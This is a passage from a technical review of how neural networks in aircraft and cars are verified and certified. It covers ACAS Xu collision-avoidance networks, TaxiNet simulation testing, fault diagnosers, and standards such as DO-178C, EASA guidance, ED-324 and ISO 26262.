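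Formal guarantees for guards depend on similar assumptions. For complicated machines, engineers sometimes train a neural network to calculate h, and the network may be wrong. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, propose checking the network during operation, only for states the machine could soon reach. This can take far less computation, because a grid over six dimensions with 100 test points in each has 10¹² points, whereas a single path needs only about 100. Their guarantee holds if the predicted region contains the machine's actual motion and each check finishes before the next observation. Weaker brakes could take the spacecraft outside that region, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

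Engineers can allow for some faults by making the guard more conservative. STARS researchers developed a version that tolerates unmodelled disturbances up to a stated size. In the braking example, a guard designed for half the normal thrust would still keep the spacecraft safe after any loss of up to half, but it would need 80 metres to stop from 2 metres per second instead of 40. The spacecraft would have to approach more slowly even on missions with no fault.

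With a fault diagnoser, the guard can avoid this drawback. It can use the normal stopping distance unless the diagnoser reports a fault, such as a thruster that has lost a fifth of its force, and then recalculate. Safety then depends on the diagnosis. If the diagnoser misses the fault, the guard brakes too late, and if it names the wrong thruster, the guard may apply the correction to the wrong direction of motion.

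## Collision avoidance and taxiing: checking every input or searching for failures

A guard that relies on a diagnosis needs evidence that the diagnosis is right. The evidence engineers can get about a network depends largely on whether they can list its inputs and the correct output for each. Two experimental aircraft networks illustrate the extremes, although neither diagnoses faults. One replaces a finite table of collision-avoidance advice, so engineers know the correct output at every point in the table. The other estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from camera images, and nobody can list all the images the camera might produce.

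### A table of turning advice

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its inputs are the distance and direction to another aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It outputs one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

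Engineers divided each input into steps, estimated the expected cost of each advisory at every combination of steps, and stored the costs in five tables, one for each previous advisory. In flight, the system chooses the advisory with the lowest cost. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) reports that each table has nearly 90 million points and takes up 944 megabytes, which is a lot for an aircraft computer. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which take up less than 3 megabytes altogether, to imitate the tables.

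### What Reluplex proved in 2017

Each of the 45 networks covers one previous advisory and one discrete value of the time until loss of vertical separation, and has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Earlier neural-network verifiers could handle only 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a solver that could handle these networks. It often had to fix only about a tenth of the neurons as on or off to determine the states of the rest. The team tested ten properties, including these seven.

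| Property | Networks tested | Result | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the highest cost | 36 | proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all | 8 and 3.5 hours |
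| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| With large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | reached the time limit |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | false | 11 hours |

The solver proved the other three properties, each for a single network, in 5.5 to 50 hours. These times are now mainly of historical interest because NNV's exact method needed only minutes for a similar check.

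The two properties were false for different reasons. The researchers later judged the 35 failures acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, so the mistake was in the property. The failure after "weak left" was a real error in the network, whose advice did not match the table, and the researchers planned to retrain it. They also warned that the solver's proofs were not fully guaranteed, because its arithmetic involved rounding.

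Such a proof covers every input in a continuous range, which the 1.5 million simulated encounters in earlier certification work could not do. But proving ten properties gives little information about the rest of the table. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables point by point. The networks matched the tables at 92 to 99 per cent of the points where the advice is "clear of conflict", but at only 57 to 70 per cent of those where the advice is to turn. An overall average would hide this difference. If 95 per cent of the points were clear of conflict, the first network would match the table at about 96 per cent of all points, while giving the wrong advice at more than two-fifths of those that need a turn. The networks were an early prototype, so some of the disagreement may come from later changes to the tables.

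### Storing the network's mistakes

If engineers can check every point in the table, they can also correct every error. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this for two simplified open-source systems, one advising turns and the other advising climbs and descents. They trained the networks, ran them at every grid point, and stored the correct advice in a small table of corrections wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the software rounds its inputs to the nearest grid point, checks that small table, and uses the network only if it finds no correction.

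| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65 per cent | 97.77 per cent |
| Stored corrections, approximately | 7,500 | 814,000 |
| Memory for the networks (MiB) | 3.22 | 1.44 |
| Memory for the corrections (MiB) | 1.54 | 221.40 |

The combined system gives the table's advice at every grid point, however inaccurate the network is, because a worse network only makes the store larger. The researchers could sensibly train and test the networks on the same data, normally a serious mistake, because the aim was to memorise a known table rather than generalise to new cases.

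The claimed memory saving is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues compare their simplified systems with a full collision-avoidance table of at least 4 GiB, but their systems cover far fewer situations. The turning system, for example, fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. The researchers estimate that a full version would have about 1.2 billion points, compared with 53,792 in theirs, and they caution against treating their memory figures as estimates for a certified system.

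Without any network, a plain list with one byte for the advice at each grid point would take 2.1 MiB for the turning system and 34.8 MiB for the climbing one. The corresponding Safety Nets are larger, at 4.76 and 222.83 MiB, mostly because they use roughly 210 to 280 bytes for each correction. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would cut the climbing system to about 20 MiB. Their study shows how to guarantee the advice, but the benefit of including a network has yet to be shown on a larger table.

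Boniol and colleagues compressed the full-size ACAS Xu tables without a network, using binary decision diagrams, which find the advice through a series of yes-or-no questions about the digits of the grid position. Where two series continue identically, the diagram stores the shared part once. This works well because neighbouring points usually have the same advice. The compressed tables take 1.8 to 2.8 megabytes each and reproduce the advice exactly, but they leave out the costs, which the system needs when it has to avoid several intruders at once.

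### Between the grid points

The Safety Net's guarantee applies only at the grid points. For other positions, the original tables interpolate by blending the scores of neighbouring points, whereas the Safety Net rounds to the nearest point, so the two can give different advice.

The turning system has grid points at distances of 5,000 and 7,000 feet. Suppose that, with everything else equal, the scores are as follows, where higher is better.

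| Distance | Weak left | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet | 10 | 4 |
| 7,000 feet | 5 | 6 |
| 6,200 feet, interpolated | 7 | 5.2 |

At 6,200 feet, interpolation gives "weak left", but the Safety Net rounds to 7,000 feet and gives "clear of conflict". In this example, the two methods disagree at every distance from 6,000 to about 6,700 feet.

Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that avoided this by dividing the inputs into 304,000 boxes, which also covered the space between grid points. Its developers used solvers to check whether the network's advice stayed consistent with the table's throughout each box, and stored the table's advice for any box where the solvers could not confirm this. But they checked only one time step and one speed for each aircraft. Checking the full system would take many more boxes.

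### Whether the table is right

Agreement with a table is good evidence of safety only if the table is right. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten Reluplex properties on their exact diagrams and found four were false in at least one of the five tables. They confirmed that every counterexample also appeared in the original tables.

Some of these failures may matter less than they seem to. Katz and colleagues tested two of the properties on only one network each, so failures in the tables for other previous advisories don't contradict the 2017 results. The other two properties concern costs, which the diagrams don't store, so Boniol's team may have tested slightly different versions. Still, the first property, which Reluplex had proved for 41 of the 45 networks, failed in three tables.

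When a table and a property disagree, either could be wrong. A Safety Net would reproduce the table, including any violation. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) instead describes correcting the networks' outputs so that all 45 networks satisfy their safety properties. Where the table violates a property, this correction could move a network's advice further from the table's. Deciding whether the table or the property is right is a matter of validation, which requires someone who understands the encounters and cannot be done by a solver.

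These checks also assume that the inputs are right. If a faulty sensor places the intruder on the wrong side, the system may give advice that is correct for the reported position but wrong for the real one.

### A network that estimates position from images

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centreline of a runway. A camera on the right wing faces forwards, and a neural network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A hand-coded controller uses these two estimates to steer. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

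A system's operational design domain is the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that developers use a description of this domain to judge whether their data are complete and representative. Developers can list every grid point in the domain for the collision-avoidance table. They can describe TaxiNet's domain as "daylight, any weather", but they cannot list every image in it, because even a grey image of 16 by 8 pixels, with 256 shades for each pixel, has about 10³⁰⁸ possible versions.

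The correct output is also hard to define. No formula computes the aircraft's position from the pixels, which is why Boeing used a network. A simulator avoids this problem by placing the aircraft at a known position and then drawing the image, so the right answer is available for every image.

### Searching for failures in a simulator

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet with VerifAI, a set of tools for finding and investigating failures. They first wrote a short program that set the conditions for each test scenario: a time between 6 am and 6 pm, one of six cloud types and an amount of rain. The program also placed the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 2,000 metres along the runway and at an angle of up to 30 degrees.

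For each scenario, the X-Plane flight simulator drew the images and calculated the aircraft's motion for 30 seconds. Since many runs began far from the centreline, the researchers relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line and then had to stay there. Of more than 4,000 random runs, only 55.2 per cent met this requirement, and in 9.1 per cent the aircraft left the runway.

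VerifAI also recorded the margin by which each run passed or failed. Under the original requirement, for example, a run that strayed at most 1.2 metres from the line would pass by 0.3 metres, and one that strayed 4 metres would fail by 2.5 metres. Plotting these margins against each scenario setting showed that TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

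A third pattern was erratic performance on cloudless afternoons, even though the images were bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow entered the images shortly after noon. When they repeated the tests with shadows switched off in the simulator, the erratic behaviour disappeared. Nothing else had changed, so this is strong evidence that the shadow was a cause. They also reran the failed scenarios with the true position in place of the network's estimate. Every run then met the requirement, so the network, not the controller, was responsible for the failures.

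The researchers next trained new versions of the network on simulated images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.2 per cent | 9.1 per cent |
| Retrained on random scenarios | 82 per cent | 3.9 per cent |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenarios | 83 per cent | 0.6 per cent |
| Retrained with extra images of the runway's start and the crossing | 86 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

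Retraining on varied scenarios removed the dependence on time of day and clouds. The extra images improved performance at the crossing, though the aircraft still typically strayed several metres from the line there, but worsened it along the rest of the runway. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the second network in the table. Adding more random images raised its success rate from 82 to 85 per cent, while adding images of the crossing lowered it to 73. Fixing one failure can therefore cause others, so engineers have to repeat all the tests after each retraining. Fremont and colleagues state that a 14 per cent failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet was only a prototype.

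### What a search without failures leaves open

If a later version passed all 4,000 random runs, the zero-failure formula used earlier for missed faults would put its failure rate below about 0.075 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, for the mix of scenarios in the program. Some scenarios in the program could still cause a failure. For example, TaxiNet could fail only when a shadow falls across a particular mark, which happens during one minute of the twelve-hour day and along 50 of the runway's 2,000 metres. One random run in 28,800 would start under those conditions, so there would be an 87 per cent chance that none of the 4,000 runs did.

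A directed search can do better by using the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. One of VerifAI's methods gradually shifts its tests towards settings that produce failures. After about 1,200 runs on a retrained network, it placed 79 per cent of its tests between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway, close to the crossing. This works well when performance declines gradually around a failure, because the small declines guide the search. It is little help in finding a failure that appears suddenly in a tiny region. Because the search does not choose its tests at random, engineers also cannot use the ordinary formula to calculate a failure rate when it finds no failures.

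Neither method can find failures in scenarios that the program cannot produce. The taxiing program contained no snow, no night-time, no second airport and no dirt on the camera lens. If it had fixed the time at noon, the search would never have found the problem with shadows. The researchers also noticed that the simulator, X-Plane, seemed to draw no rain below a setting of about 25 per cent, so a test labelled "light rain" could have been dry.

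### Working out which errors are safe

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) calculated how wrong TaxiNet's estimates could be before the aircraft became unsafe, rather than trying to show that the estimates were accurate. They defined safe as staying within 8 metres of the centreline and turning no more than 35 degrees from it.

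The researchers modelled the controller and the aircraft's motion as a finite set of states and left out the camera and the network. In the simplest version, the aircraft is in the left, middle or right third of the taxiway and points left, straight or right, which gives nine possible estimates of its position and heading. They first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct. They then allowed any estimate at any moment and worked backwards from the unsafe states to find which estimates would lead there.

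Suppose the aircraft is in the middle, pointing straight ahead, but the network places it in the left third. The controller turns right, and the aircraft moves into the right third, pointing right. It will leave the taxiway or turn too far unless the controller turns left. The correct estimate, "right third, pointing right", produces a left turn, but so do "middle, pointing right" and "right third, pointing straight", so all three are safe.

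| True state | Safe estimates, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Middle, pointing straight | 9 |
| Middle, pointing right | 6 |
| Right third, pointing straight | 6 |
| Right third, pointing right | 3 |

The same numbers apply to the left side. The table is close to a written requirement for the network, which previously had none, and it shows where accuracy matters most. Engineers can test whether the network meets the requirement on any image with a known position, but they can't prove that it does so for all images, and Păsăreanu and colleagues consider such a proof infeasible.

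The proposed run-time monitor follows the sequence of estimates and stops the system before it acts on an unsafe one. It doesn't need the aircraft's true position, because it computes the possible states from the known starting state and the commands the estimates produce. With 303 possible estimates instead of nine, the monitor had only 301 states, and a laptop calculated it in 82 seconds.

The drawback is that the monitor would intervene often. The researchers tested the network on 11,108 images, and it recognised only 52 per cent of those in which the aircraft pointed right. The error rates they list imply that an aircraft starting in the middle and pointing straight has about an 8 per cent chance of triggering the monitor by the network's second estimate. Over longer runs the chance approaches 100 per cent, though more slowly for a more accurate network. The monitor makes an inaccurate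 network safe mostly by stopping it, so the network still has to be accurate enough to be useful.

The guarantee also depends on the model of the aircraft. If the nose-wheel steering jams, a left-turn command no longer turns the aircraft left, and an estimate that the table lists as safe may be unsafe. To cover this fault, engineers would have to include it in the model and repeat the calculation.

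### Where fault diagnosis falls

Fault diagnosis lies between these two cases. As in the collision-avoidance table, engineers can know the right answer, because a simulator that injects a fault can label the resulting recording automatically. But as with the camera images, nobody has a complete list of inputs.

A thousand processors could check the whole list of known faults in about 20 hours by simulating each of the 71 million combinations counted at the start. However, each simulation would record its fault with only one pattern of noise and one starting time.

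Storing corrections would not fill these gaps. A Safety Net works because every encounter rounds to a grid point that the engineers have already checked. A diagnoser receives long, noisy recordings that almost never repeat, so a stored correction would hardly ever match a new recording. The method could still suit a diagnoser that first reduces its data to a few coarse numbers, as long as the software that reduces the data is also correct.

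A simulator search is easier to transfer to fault diagnosers. The scenario program would set the fault, its severity, its starting time and the weather, and the search would look for misdiagnoses. Engineers could then investigate the causes by switching off one effect at a time, as the TaxiNet researchers did. The program would have to allow for different faults that produce the same readings, for instance by accepting either label.

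Engineers could also work out which misdiagnoses are harmless. Take a drone with four motors, each of which can have a broken wire or a lost propeller. The diagnoser has nine possible labels, including "healthy". If the flight software responds to both faults by switching off the affected motor and adjusting the others, confusing a broken wire with a lost propeller on the same motor does no harm. Naming the wrong motor would switch off a healthy one, and the drone might crash. For each fault, two of the nine labels are therefore safe. A test that counted both kinds of error equally would measure the risk poorly.

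This calculation requires a model of how the drone flies with each fault, and the search requires a simulator that can produce each fault. If a motor mount can loosen in a way that nobody has modelled, the scenario program cannot select that fault, and the table of safe labels has no row for it.

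## What aviation and automotive rules ask of a trained network

Before a fault diagnoser can fly on a certified aircraft, its developer has to satisfy an aviation authority that the evidence for it is strong enough given the harm a wrong diagnosis could do. For example, an electric air taxi might have eight lift motors and a neural network that reads each motor's current, speed, temperature and vibration. A wrong label wastes some of the mechanics' time if they use the output only to plan extra inspections, but it could bring the aircraft down if the flight computer shuts down any motor the network labels faulty. The same network therefore needs far more evidence for the second use.

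### Evidence in proportion to harm

Aviation engineers first assess the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft and the people in it. Under DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2011, the severity of that effect determines how many objectives the software's developers must meet.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Strictest coverage measure | Highest failure rate per flight hour |
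|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | catastrophic | 71 | MC/DC | 1 in a billion |
| B | hazardous | 69 | every decision outcome | 1 in 10 million |
| C | major | 62 | every statement | 1 in 100,000 |
| D | minor | 26 | none | 1 in 1,000 |
| E | none | 0 | none | none set |

The rates in the last column come from European guidance for large aeroplanes. They limit how often an aircraft function may fail, and engineers calculate a function's failure rate from the failure rates of its hardware. DO-178C gives no failure rate for software at any level.

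From level C upwards, developers must write low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to turn straight into code. They must also show that these requirements correctly refine the high-level ones and that the code implements them. A trained network cannot meet these objectives as written, because nobody specifies what each weight is for. If a developer declared the weights to be the low-level requirements, the code would match them perfectly, but a reviewer would still have to confirm that several thousand numbers correctly refine "report a failed motor within half a second", which nobody can do by reading them. The structural coverage objective is easy to meet, but, as explained earlier, meeting it shows very little about a network.

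Other objectives apply to a network with little change, including version control, limits on execution time and memory, and tests against the high-level requirements. At level D, developers do not have to verify low-level requirements or source code, or measure structural coverage, so a network used for a minor function can come much closer to meeting the existing guidance.

### A second V for data and training

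Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. Requirements run down the left side to the code, and tests run up the right side, each matched to a level of requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, added a second V for data and training, making a W. EASA called their first joint report a major step towards "learning assurance", the planned activities that give confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the public version of their second joint report, sets out the steps. The right-hand column below applies them to the air taxi.

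| Step | What the air-taxi team would produce |
|---|---|
| Requirements management | Required detection rate, delay and false-alarm rate, and the conditions in which they apply |
| Data management | Labelled recordings of healthy and faulty motors, divided into training, validation and test sets |
| Learning process management | A plan that fixes the metrics, candidate network designs, software and hardware before training |
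| Model training | One network, chosen after repeated training and comparison on the validation set |
| Learning process verification | Results on the test set, with the failures passed to the safety assessment |
| Model implementation | A version that runs on the aircraft's processor |
| Inference model verification and integration | Speed, memory use and accuracy measured on that processor |
| Independent data and learning verification | A separate check that the data meet the requirements and that the team used them correctly |
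| Requirements verification | Conventional tests of the complete diagnoser |

The team could produce everything in this table with existing tools. EASA also expects explanations suited to their readers. Engineers need to trace why the network gave an answer, while a pilot might need only the name of the motor and the abnormal current reading. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that developers must record data while the system is in service, for safety monitoring and accident investigation.

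The data must be complete, covering every part of the operational design domain, and representative, containing each condition about as often as it occurs in service. These requirements are hard to meet together when faults are rare. If an air taxi has one motor fault in 10,000 flight hours, a million one-minute recordings of ordinary flights would contain only one or two faults, too few to train or test a diagnoser. The team has to add thousands of injected faults, which makes the data more complete but no longer representative. It must then weight its test results by how often each fault occurs in service, and those frequencies are uncertain.

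### How far test results carry over

EASA's guidance calls for a quantifiable generalization bound, a limit on how much worse the network may perform on new data than on the data its developers used. The simplest bound comes from a test set that played no part in training. If it contains n independent recordings, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the measured one by more than ε is at most

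e^(−2nε²).

For a margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, the team needs n = ln 20 / (2 × 0.01²), or about 15,000 recordings. If the measured error rate is 0.5 per cent, the team can then claim that the true rate is no more than 1.5 per cent.

If the team tries 100 networks on the same test set and keeps the best, one of them may have done well by luck, and the probability of a misleading result is up to 100 times higher. Restoring the same confidence takes about 38,000 recordings. Cima and colleagues therefore warn that the guarantee may no longer be valid unless developers control any repeated use of the test set.

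A bound based on the training data must cover every network that training could have produced. With 10,000 weights of 8 bits each, there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, and by the same reasoning the developer needs about 277 million recordings. Sharper bounds exist, but a developer with a small network and an ordinary budget will probably rely on separate test data. In either case, the bound holds only if data in service follow the same distribution as the recordings.

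The network that passes the test may also differ from the one that flies. Developers usually train a network on powerful computers and then convert it for a small aircraft processor, often with less precise numbers. The two-neuron vibration network from earlier outputs 0.02 at x = 1.24 and correctly reports a worn bearing. If the aircraft's software rounds x to the nearest 0.05, x becomes 1.25, the output falls to zero and the network reports a healthy bearing. EASA's guidance therefore requires developers to document each conversion and show that it does not degrade the network's behaviour. If they later change the processor, they have to work out which evidence to produce again.

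### Faults outside the declared domain

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as requiring organisations to define each system's operational domain and show that their data accurately represent it. The air-taxi team can do this for flight conditions, such as temperatures from −20 to 40 °C and winds up to a stated speed. But motor health is also an operating condition for a diagnoser, and nobody can state its full range.

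The team could declare a domain that contains only healthy motors and a list of known faults. Its data could then be complete for that domain, and its documents might pass an audit. But if a motor mount worked loose in a way nobody had listed, the fault would lie outside the domain, and the measured accuracy would no longer apply. According to Cima and colleagues, any performance guarantee requires that the inputs fit the distribution identified during development, so the aircraft needs a monitor to check this.

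Such a monitor has the same task as an open-set diagnoser, and developers can likewise test it only on known faults. It also cannot simply switch the diagnoser off when the readings look strange, because a new fault may be causing them. The aircraft therefore needs a safe response that does not depend on knowing the fault.

The team might instead define the domain by effect, such as any loss of more than 20 per cent of a motor's thrust, whatever the cause. This requirement is better because engineers can inject thrust losses of every size at every motor without listing their causes. However, the network's inputs are current, temperature and vibration, and two causes of the same thrust loss can produce very different readings. Data that cover every thrust loss may still leave out most of the sensor patterns. A diagnoser that uses residuals from a physical model of thrust would be less vulnerable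 to this gap than a classifier trained on labelled faults.

EASA (2026) suggests that authorities ask applicants whether their evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and what the system should not be used for. For a diagnoser, the excluded uses would include identifying kinds of fault absent from the development data. An airline could still use such a diagnoser, as long as its crews and flight software did not treat "no fault found" as proof that a motor is healthy.

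### The European proposal and its legal status

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. It proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, covering assurance, human factors and ethics, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. EASA sorts applications by how much authority they have over decisions. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

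| Level | Role of the AI system | Example on the air taxi |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information with no link to decisions | Sorts stored motor recordings |
| 1 | Assists a person | Tells the pilot which motor seems faulty |
| 2 | Cooperates with a person and may act under supervision | Shuts down the motor while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | Acts with little or no human intervention | Shuts down the motor on an aircraft with no pilot |

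These levels are separate from the severity levels in DO-178C. A Level 1 system can still contribute to a catastrophe if the pilot shuts down the wrong motor on its advice. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, which correspond to Levels 1 and 2. It therefore leaves out pilotless aircraft, where automatic diagnosis may matter most. In June 2026, EASA released further draft guidance that adds Level 3. EASA (2026) describes that draft as an exploration for the aviation community, and comments closed on 12 August.

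Halldale quotes EASA as saying that continuous or online learning in operation is not permitted in certified environments. Under the proposal, developers must train the system offline and introduce each update through a documented change process. NASA's F-15 controller changed its weights within seconds of a fault, so it could not qualify. The docking networks trained by reinforcement learning would not break this rule, because their weights were fixed before use, but reinforcement learning appears only in the June draft.

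The proposal is not yet binding. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* explains that the agency uses these notices to consult on draft material before it issues formal Opinions and Decisions. The comment period ended on 10 March 2026, according to EASA's register. In September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet responded to the comments.

A second proposal is meant to build the general specifications into the rules for particular areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA would issue it in 2026. EASA's register contained no such proposal in late July, and AVweb described it in September as still to come. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets the terms for the rulemaking, lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks that the agency intends to amend, in areas from airworthiness to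 ground handling.

In the meantime, developers can apply for approval case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that EASA sets special conditions based on its guidance papers and will initially accept only networks trained offline by supervised learning and assigned to level C or below. A developer also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

### The joint industry standard

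Developers also need an agreed method for meeting such general specifications. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, has been preparing one, ED-324/ARP6983, since 2019. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to US regulators, describes a first issue that covers only networks trained by supervised learning that do not adapt in use, up to level C. The first issue excludes information security and human factors.

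The draft treats the network and the data processing it needs as a single unit, the machine-learning constituent. This is sensible for fault diagnosis. The solver's proofs did not cover the software that built the satellite diagnoser's histograms, but the draft would require the diagnoser's developers to provide assurance for that software too.

Publication of ED-324 has slipped repeatedly. EUROCAE at one point aimed for the end of 2025. By August 2025 the committee had moved the target to June 2026 and had about 1,800 comments from a first ballot to address. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the document as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The committee plans to publish supporting information, example uses and an analysis of reinforcement learning by the middle of 2027.

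### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety starts from the existing certification process and allows new methods only where current ones are clearly insufficient. Under the roadmap, initial approvals will cover only "learned" systems, whose weights are fixed, and not "learning" systems, which keep changing in operation. The FAA also wants developers to begin with narrow functions of low criticality.

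Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one such case, in which Collins Aerospace replaced a slow calculation with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because it was only level D, and the pilot could ignore the advice. The company described the network's design, operational domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method of compliance in a formal document called an issue paper.

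This is a useful precedent for a diagnoser that only gives advice, though a recommended altitude is much easier to check than a diagnosis. The network imitates an existing calculation, so engineers can compute the right answer for any input, but they have no calculation that gives the right answer for an unfamiliar fault. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a 2026 report in a US transport repository, still finds uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

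The two authorities differ more in method than in what they will currently approve. Both are starting with fixed networks and less critical functions, so neither has a normal route to approval for a learning flight controller.

### From ISO 26262 to unforeseen scenarios on the road

Carmakers work mainly with ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Its four integrity levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D, depend on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver could control it. Its software requirements, much like those of DO-178C, are written for software with a readable design and code. After a series of workshops with automotive experts in Sweden, Borg, Englund and colleagues reported in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2019) that ISO 26262 largely conflicts with the nature of deep neural networks.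 They recommended borrowing methods from aerospace, testing whole systems in simulation, and surrounding networks with "safety cages", which are similar to the run-time guards described earlier.

ISO 26262 also sets numerical targets for handling hardware faults. One applies to the single-point fault metric, which is roughly the share of the hardware's failure rate that comes from faults that are harmless or caught by a safety mechanism. The target is 99 per cent for ASIL D and 97 per cent for ASIL C.

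Suppose a steering sensor can fail in three known ways, all dangerous if the diagnoser misses them.

| Fault mode | Failures per billion hours | Share the diagnoser catches | Caught per billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck reading | 60 | 100 per cent | 60 |
| Constant offset | 30 | 99 per cent | 29.7 |
| Slow drift | 10 | 95 per cent | 9.5 |
| Total | 100 | 99.2 per cent | 99.2 |

The design meets the ASIL D target. If the sensor also has an unlisted fault mode that occurs 5 times per billion hours and always escapes detection, the true figure is 99.2/105, or 94.5 per cent, which misses even the ASIL C target. The engineers would still report 99.2 per cent, because they calculate the metric only from the fault modes they listed.

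A later standard, ISO 21448 (2022), covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sunlight. It classifies scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Developers redesign the system or restrict its use to address known hazards, then search for unknown ones through varied simulations and road tests. They cannot find every hazard, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

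This division fits a learned diagnoser rather well. A loose motor mount is a fault, but a network that labels it "worn bearing" is working as its developers built it. The mistake comes from the limits of the network's design and data, which ISO 21448 addresses. The standard also acknowledges unknown scenarios, which is more realistic than claiming complete data, although it gives developers no way to count the scenarios they have not found.

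ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) connects both standards to machine learning in road vehicles. It covers how to select and check data, how to develop and monitor AI components, and how to argue that they are safe enough. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard and later revise or replace.

### Research measured against IEC 61508-3

ISO 26262 grew out of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. Part 3 of IEC 61508 covers software and has four safety integrity levels. For the upper three, it lists two methods as not recommended: "artificial intelligence – fault correction" and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges a system after a fault. A learned fault-tolerant controller may well combine both methods, and developers who use a method with this rating have to justify it.

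In the review mentioned at the start, Zhang and Li compared published research with the goals of IEC 61508-3. They retrieved 950 papers from six digital libraries and selected 83, published from 2011 to 2018. They then examined which of nine desirable properties the research addressed across four phases of development. Correctness, completeness, freedom from built-in faults, and fault tolerance had received the most attention.

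Few studies dealt with repeatability, which matters because training the same network twice can produce different weights. A result that depends on a lucky training run is poor evidence for the next version. None of the studies concentrated on precisely defined test configurations or on defence against common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts.

These counts show which topics researchers had worked on but don't measure how well their methods succeeded. The sample also predates most of the solver results and open-set diagnosers discussed earlier, so it records early gaps and may not describe current research.

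### Process evidence and the required failure rate

The case for approving networks on process evidence depends on restricting their use. SAE International and EUROCAE exclude functions above level C and learning during operation from their draft, and argue that this guards against the uncertainties of a new technology. Developers must do more work as the possible harm increases, and the usual safety assessment of the whole aircraft still applies. Supporters can also point out that authorities have approved conventional software on process evidence for decades, without a demonstrated failure rate.

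The objection is that a well-documented process does not show how often the network will be wrong. Unlike conventional process evidence, learning assurance has neither a design that reviewers can read nor a long record of use in service, so it is unclear how much completing the W-shaped process lowers the failure rate. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects more strongly, telling Halldale that systems whose decision-making nobody can understand or track are unsuitable for safety-critical use.

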